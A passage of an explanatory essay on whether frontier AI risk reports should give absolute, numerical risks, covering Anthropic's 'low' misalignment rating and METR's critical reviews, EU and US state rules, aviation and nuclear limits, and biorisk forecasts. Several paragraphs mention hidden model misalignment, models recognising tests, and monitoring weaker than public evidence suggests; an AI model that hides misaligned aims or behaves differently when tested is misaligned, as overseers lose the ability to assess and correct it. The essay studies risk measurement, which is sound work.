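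The similarity between OpenAI's 0.07% of users and Sharma and colleagues' 0.076% of conversations is a coincidence. OpenAI counted users based on the state they seemed to be in, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations based on their possible effects on the user. Converting the share of conversations into a share of users requires knowing how the risky conversations are distributed among users. If every user had ten conversations a week, the share of users with at least one risky conversation could be anywhere from 0.076% to 0.76%.

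About 720 conversations in the sample (0.048%) showed signs of actual distortion. This figure is closer to a count of harm, but there is no baseline for how often the same harm would have occurred without Claude. Someone who asks Claude to confirm a conspiracy theory might otherwise have found confirmation in an online forum, or dropped the idea after talking to a friend. Subtracting the baseline would lower the figure, and correcting for the undercount that Sharma and colleagues suspect would raise it, but neither correction can be estimated from the transcripts.

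### "Low" risk from misalignment

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models was "very low, but not fully negligible". A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of July 15, 2026, raised the rating to "low". Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers can't tell from these ratings whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

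The rating rests on a chain of claims that are also expressed in words. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. If a model did, Anthropic thinks safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. One reader might take these phrases to mean 1% and 70%, which gives a risk of 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.3%. Another might take them to mean 10% and 55%, which gives 0.1 × 0.45 = 4.5%. Both readers would still have to allow for the chance that such a model never attempts anything catastrophic.

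Anthropic gives four arguments for its conclusion that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". It considers hidden misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, and also based on its assessment of the current ones. Its experiments with deliberately adversarial training and a review of the training the models actually received each make it "somewhat unlikely". The conclusion is stronger than any of the four arguments, which is reasonable if they are independent, because separate pieces of moderate evidence can add up to strong evidence. However, the arguments could share a weakness. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could undermine its assessments of both the earlier and the current models.

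METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. On this view, the risk could rise as models improve, even if Anthropic's safety work stays as good as it is now.

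They were much more critical of the evidence, calling it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one, so a "low" rating from those methods is weaker evidence of low risk than it sounds. They also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

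Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions.

METR had much wider access for a second review, which covered the danger that models will speed up AI research itself. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July. But it thinks the models may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

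Anthropic kept the misalignment rating for Claude Mythos 5.2 at "low" in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees but complains that such ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data, the scores rise moderately, and the company then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. For biological weapons, Mowshowitz asks what higher score would have triggered the next threshold.

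### What the rules ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring an estimate of absolute risk. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, such as help with making biological weapons or a loss of human control over a model. But they may express the estimate in words, without publishing a number. The code's examples include a single rating such as "moderate", a probability of "unlikely" paired with a "high" impact, and a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

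California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and to summarise the assessments when they release a new model. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law sets no minimum probability for a risk to count as material.

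SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised yearly summary of these reports. As with other incident counts, readers can't calculate a rate from it unless developers also disclose how much people used their models.

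New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, both take effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York law will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could check whether a company had evidence for a rating of "low", which is roughly what METR did for Anthropic.

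Neither the EU code nor SB 53 requires a numerical estimate of absolute risk, and neither do the New York and Illinois duties described by The Paypers and Morrison Foerster. The American laws also focus on catastrophes, for which data are scarcest. Bad medical advice that injures one person at a time would generally fall below California's threshold, even if a chatbot gave it to thousands of people. However, a developer with access to its own traffic could estimate how often such harm occurs far more reliably than it could estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

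## Should frontier AI risk reports state absolute risks?

Whether a frontier AI risk report should state absolute risks depends on the kind of harm. A developer needs a harm rate and an exposure to state an absolute risk, and also needs a comparator to say how much harm its model adds. It can have all three for everyday failures, but not for catastrophes.

| | Frequent harms | Rare, severe harms to individuals | Single catastrophes |
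|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A chatbot confirms a user's delusion | A user dies after following wrong advice about a dose | A model helps someone start an epidemic |
| Rate | Graders can count cases in traffic | Researchers need follow-up or health records | No past cases to count |
| Exposure | The developer knows it | The developer knows it | Years, not conversations |
| Comparator | An earlier model, but seldom life without a chatbot | Health statistics for similar people | Past events for some risks, none for others |

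Developers have most of the data they need to estimate absolute risks for frequent harms. OpenAI forecasts failures per 100,000 responses and knows how many responses ChatGPT gives, so it could publish an expected number of failures in each category, with a range. This would count harmful responses rather than injuries, and there would usually be no comparison with people who don't use a chatbot. A regulator could still see whether a failure happens ten times a day or ten thousand.

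Severe harms to individuals are harder to count, because traffic doesn't show what happened to the user afterwards. Suppose 10 in 100,000 people suffer a serious injury each year, and a chatbot raises the risk among its users to 12 in 100,000. With 100 million users, that is 2,000 additional injuries a year. To detect the difference, researchers would have to follow about 4.3 million users and as many similar non-users for a year. National health records could cover that many people, but someone would have to link them to chatbot use. Until then, a developer can report the number of cases it knows about as a lower bound, along with the number of users and how it searched for cases.

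Most of the disagreement concerns catastrophes. Counting conversations doesn't help much there, because a single user could be enough to cause one.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, describes the limits that other industries set on risk. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once per billion flight-hours, or about 114,000 years of non-stop flight. British nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if its yearly chance of killing a member of the public is above 1 in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in a million. Many industries use two limits like these. If a risk falls between them, the company must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

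No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into smaller failures whose rates they can estimate. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree starts from one fault and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of these methods to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors.

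Suppose a reactor overheats only if two pumps fail, and each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if both also depend on a cable that fails once in 1,000 attempts, the risk is about 11 times higher. The accuracy of a risk assessment therefore depends on whether it includes the shared causes of failure.

Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted the method to AI, but they point out that nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates. They compare the task to assessing a control system that might change its own logic while running.

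### What absolute figures make possible

Researchers can learn from absolute figures because the figures can turn out to be wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a forecast that AI will multiply the damage from some kind of attack by ten. If yearly damage stays flat, researchers know the forecast failed and can look for the mistake. A forecast of a "significant" increase is much harder to refute. This argument is convincing for cyberattacks, which happen every day, but weaker for catastrophes. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 1.5%, there is a 47% chance that 50 years will pass without one.

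Absolute figures also let a company compare dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. Percentage increases don't allow this, because they leave out the baseline.

Setting limits may be the most important use of absolute risks. A company that sets a limit before it tests a model will find it harder to argue afterwards that the risk it found is acceptable. But the limit has to include a probability as well as a severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave xAI no credit on this point because xAI's framework described the risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage only as "non-trivial".

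Even a precise estimate doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Regulators in different industries and countries accept yearly probabilities from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion for an accident that kills 1,000 people, a 100,000-fold range. Greater benefits can justify a higher limit, but someone has to measure them. Maritime regulators took their ratio of risk to benefit from aviation and used company revenue to measure benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect the value of scientific advances.

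They recommend a compromise in which a company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then uses a risk model to work out which abilities would push the risk above that limit, and finally tests its models for those abilities. The risk estimate would inform the decision to release a model but not determine it, because such estimates are still unreliable. This seems sensible, but outsiders can check the company's reasoning only if it also publishes the limit and the risk model.

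### Estimating a risk with no past cases

Some critics think that estimates of this kind should not inform public policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) considers three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with accidents among similar drivers, but no set of events is similar to human extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate the risk from a theory. Astronomers can do this for large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. The third is personal judgment, but people's judgments differ enormously.

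In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a similarly wide spread among 1,321 AI researchers, with a median of 5% and the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. Language models gave answers close to 10%, and the answers from newer models were closer together than those from older ones. This doesn't show that the answers are right, because they could all reflect the same opinions in the models' training data.

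Track records can't identify the best forecasters of such rare events either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, each would have to make around 100 million forecasts before the first was 95% likely to have the better score. A person who says 1% when the true probability is 1 in a million can therefore keep an excellent record. Scoring rules also penalize a forecast that is far too low much more than one that is too high, which may push estimates upwards.

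One reply is that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it writes the level down. This shows that someone has to judge the risk, but not that a published number would be a good guide for anyone else. A better reply is that extinction is an extreme case, whereas cyberattacks and epidemics have a history that forecasters can start from. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the lack of similar past events as a matter of degree, and they accept that forecasts may help companies with their own decisions. They object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of numbers that nobody can explain.

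### An expert survey on AI-enabled epidemics

One estimate of a catastrophic risk does have a comparator. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI gained certain abilities. The table gives the median expert's answers.

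| Scenario | Risk in 2028 | Increase over the baseline | Years per additional epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | | |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about solving laboratory problems | 1.5% | 1.2 points | 83 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 0.95 points | 105 |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% | 0.1 points | 1,000 |

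In the first scenario, the annual risk rises fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%. This increase of 1.2 percentage points gives an NNH of 83 years. If the forecast were right and the risk stayed constant, there would be on average one additional epidemic for every 83 years in which AI had this ability. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would rise from 3% to 14%. Because readers could easily take the NNH to mean that 1 in 83 users or models would cause an epidemic, or that the world would be safe for 82 years, it would be better to report the two annual risks themselves.

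The baseline is the experts' overall forecast for 2028, so it already includes whatever chance they gave to these abilities and is not the risk in a world without AI. The forecasts also may not be fully consistent. An AI that enabled half of non-experts to make influenza sounds more dangerous than one that did well on a test, yet the median forecast risk for it is slightly lower. The gap is small enough to be noise, which suggests that the second digit of these estimates carries little information.

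The table is more useful for comparing policies. In the influenza scenario, the safeguards cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points, or about one fewer epidemic every 118 years. This removes nearly all of the increase in risk, which could still be true if every figure in the table were several times too high.

The virology scenario had already come true, as OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team on the test by April 2025. Most participants had expected this only after 2030. Taken literally, the survey now implies a risk of 1.5%. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they found a median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028. The middle half of those forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The two surveys asked different people slightly different questions, so their results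 don't directly contradict each other. Still, they suggest that how experts say an event would change their beliefs is a poor guide to what experts believe after it happens.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to predict something that could be checked, the result of a laboratory trial. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecaster expected 12% of those with only the internet to complete the three main tasks, and 27% of those who also had language models. The actual figures were 6.6% with only the internet and 5.2% with language models as well. After 65 of the forecasters learned this, 26 lowered their estimates of the outbreak risk, 30 kept them and 9 raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said a future trial in which 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without them would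 raise it to 0.7%.

The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. The reported percentages are consistent with 4 successes among 77 people with language models and 5 among 76 without. The Newcombe interval for the difference runs from a success rate about 10 percentage points lower with models to one 7 points higher. The models of mid-2025 could therefore have doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it, and models have improved since. But the trial shows that researchers can test one step towards a catastrophe without waiting for one to happen. Jackson and colleagues recommend more experiments of this kind.

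### Adaptive attackers and false precision

Unlike the weather an aircraft flies through, attackers search for weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models describe one likely attack against fixed defences, while real attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. An estimate could be out of date within months. They suggest revising it after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable model or the discovery of a new kind of attack, but worry that the field lacks the people and money to keep up. However, a rating of "low" goes out of date just as quickly, and it gives readers fewer stated assumptions to check against new developments.

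Baselines are also becoming harder to measure. As criminals use AI for more of their work, fewer attacks carried out without AI will be available for comparison. Jackson and colleagues think experiments with recruited participants may eventually be the only way to estimate how much AI adds.

A more detailed risk model isn't necessarily more accurate. A model with five inputs has 10 pairs of inputs that might be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45. Most risk models assume that their inputs are all independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. As with the pumps that share a cable, assuming independence can make the risk look much too small.

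In two of the nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the AI models of late 2025 appeared to reduce the expected damage from cyberattacks. This odd result arose partly because the researchers used language models to simulate experts, which gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average, even if the attacks haven't changed. In the one scenario that human experts also assessed, their estimates of the increase in risk could be more than ten times those of the simulated experts.

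The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so other experts could see exactly where they disagree, which is difficult with a verbal rating. Jackson and colleagues add that two risk models may give very different totals and still rank the same safeguard as most helpful. These are good reasons to publish the calculations, but they don't justify putting a single figure in a headline.

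### Choosing a denominator

A developer can make an absolute risk look small without changing the data. Suppose a chatbot causes 1,000 additional serious injuries a year among 100 million users, who each receive 1,000 responses. One million of these users are especially vulnerable, perhaps because they have had psychosis before, and they suffer 900 of the injuries.

| Denominator | Risk of a serious injury |
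|---|---|
| Responses | 1 in 100 million |
| Users, per year | 1 in 100,000 |
| Vulnerable users, per year | 1 in 1,100 |
| All other users, per year | 1 in 990,000 |

All four figures are correct. A company would probably prefer the first, and someone campaigning against it might quote the third, or just the total of 1,000. The developer could meet this objection by publishing the total, the risk per user, and the risk for the most vulnerable group it can identify. Treating such groups separately has a precedent, since American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for places such as schools and hospitals.

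Regulators can prevent selective reporting by fixing the unit before anyone knows the results, as they did with flight-hours in aviation and reactor-years in nuclear power. They also have to specify which events count. The US regulator of rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast pressure. It replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, about the same total. If each AI model had its own limit of 1 in 10,000, ten models could together pose a risk of about 1 in 1,000 while each stayed within its limit.

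Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit on harm within 12 months of a model's release could miss harm from biological weapons, which can take several years to develop. They also warn that any limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest that companies ask separate assessors to estimate each step of an attack, so that no assessor can easily steer the overall estimate, and that regulators check the results.

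### Averages and worst cases

Averages can hide the difference between steady harm and rare disasters. Righetti (2025), in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that certain AI abilities might raise the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, and describes this as 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Even at the higher risk, about 99 years out of 100 would have no such epidemic, so a typical year would have none of these deaths.

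Conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes (usually the worst 5%), is one way to show the difference. Suppose one technology kills 1,500 people every year, and another has a 1.5% chance each year of killing 100,000. Both cause 1,500 deaths a year on average. In the worst 5% of years, the first still causes 1,500, but the second averages 30,000.

This measure adds little for very rare events. If a disaster has less than a 5% chance in a given year and the other years are harmless, the average of the worst 5% of years is always 20 times the overall average, so it depends on the same uncertain probability. Averaging the worst 1% of years instead would raise the second technology's figure to 100,000, so a report should also give the disaster's probability and size.

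For ordinary failures, a developer can measure the tail directly. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) scores eleven models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts and compares each model's average with its worst 5%. The paper argues that averages conceal large differences in the worst answers, but its results give this limited support, because both measures rank the models in the same order except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places. The scores are meant for comparing models and don't estimate how often people suffer harm.

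### Safety cases and defined levels

Some developers use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case shows the reasoning behind a decision, so critics can challenge a specific step. It doesn't have to include an estimate of how likely harm is, and assigning probabilities to its claims is difficult. If an argument depends on ten independent claims and the company is 99% sure of each, the company can be only about 90% sure that all ten are true.

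*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes estimating the probability of each doubt that could defeat a safety case's argument, and tries using 50 copies of a small language model as the experts who make the estimates. This makes the doubts explicit, but the probabilities are still judgments. Jackson and colleagues see safety cases and risk models as complementary, because a safety case can use the results of a risk model as evidence.

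For catastrophes, the most practical format may be a verbal level with published bounds. Suppose "low" meant a yearly risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and "very low" meant the band below it. If a rating in Anthropic's reports then changed from "very low" to "low", readers would know roughly how much the risk had grown. Wisakanto and colleagues, who also favour bands, multiply the probability that a dangerous ability exists, the probability that someone misuses it, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. Multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. If each probability lies between 1% and 10%, the result could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, although the extremes are unlikely. A company with that much uncertainty should report several bands instead of one.

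A risk report should also list the dangers its estimate leaves out. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current methods give something close to a lower bound, because they cover only the scenarios that assessors chose to model. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that it is acceptably low. Publishing every scenario in detail might help an attacker, so experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop favoured publishing the main results and sharing sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies.
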